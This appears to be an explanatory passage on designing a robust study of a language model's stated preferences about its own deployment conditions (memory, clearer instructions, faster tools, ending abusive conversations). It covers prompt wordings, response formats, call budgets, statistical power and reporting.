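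### A protocol for the deployment question

The researcher writes ten wordings of her request, some casual, and has two people check that all ten ask for the same thing, with the most important change first. She sends every request in a new conversation. For the open request, she uses the four formats that help tell apart the losses caused by short answers: prose, prose followed by a ranked list, a ranked list only, and a ranked list with permission to say that the question doesn't apply.

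The researcher does a pilot run to find out which changes the model tends to mention. Suppose they are memory, clearer instructions, faster tools and a way to end abusive conversations. She offers these four as options and adds "no change" as a fifth, to see whether the model chooses any of the changes when it doesn't have to.

| Part | Design | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot of the open request | 4 formats × 5 wordings × 5 repeats | 100 |
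| Open request | 4 formats × 10 wordings × 10 repeats | 400 |
| Ranking the five options | 10 wordings × 20 shuffles | 200 |
| Choosing between two options, or "no preference" | 10 pairs × 2 orders × 10 wordings × 2 repeats | 400 |
| Yes-or-no questions about the four changes | 4 changes × 2 opposite questions × 10 wordings × 5 repeats | 400 |
| Total | | 1,500 |

Coding each of the 500 open replies with two models takes another 1,000 calls. If wordings differ by about 10 points, as in the earlier example, this design can detect a difference of roughly 17 points between two formats of the open request. In the paired choices, an option has to win about 67% of the time to be clearly ahead. Closer pairs should count as ties unless she collects more data.

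The pilot also shows where extra calls would help most. If the replies vary mainly between wordings, she should use more wordings and fewer repeats. The benefit of extra calls can shrink quickly. Messing estimates that, on a safety benchmark, three wordings and three judges would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost of a single wording and judge. Five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

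She has four instruments, but Hung's variances imply that a dependable ranking for one model would take about 11. She should therefore spend any leftover money on new instruments, such as ratings or a tool the model can use, before adding more repeats of these four.

Her report should include:

- how often each change appears and comes first in each format, with margins of error that allow for differences between wordings;
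- how often answers change between repeats, between wordings and between option orders, as three separate figures;
- the numbers of refusals, "no preference" answers and unreadable replies;
- the combined ranking, with its ties and total disagreements, and a list of the pairs whose order differs between instruments;
- the exact prompts, the model version, the dates, and how often the coders agreed.

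Her main finding might then read: "The model ranked memory above faster tools with every instrument. A request for a way to end abusive conversations appeared in 80% of prose replies and 5% of bare lists, and the model chose this option over no change in 70% of paired choices. We found no stable order between memory and clearer instructions."
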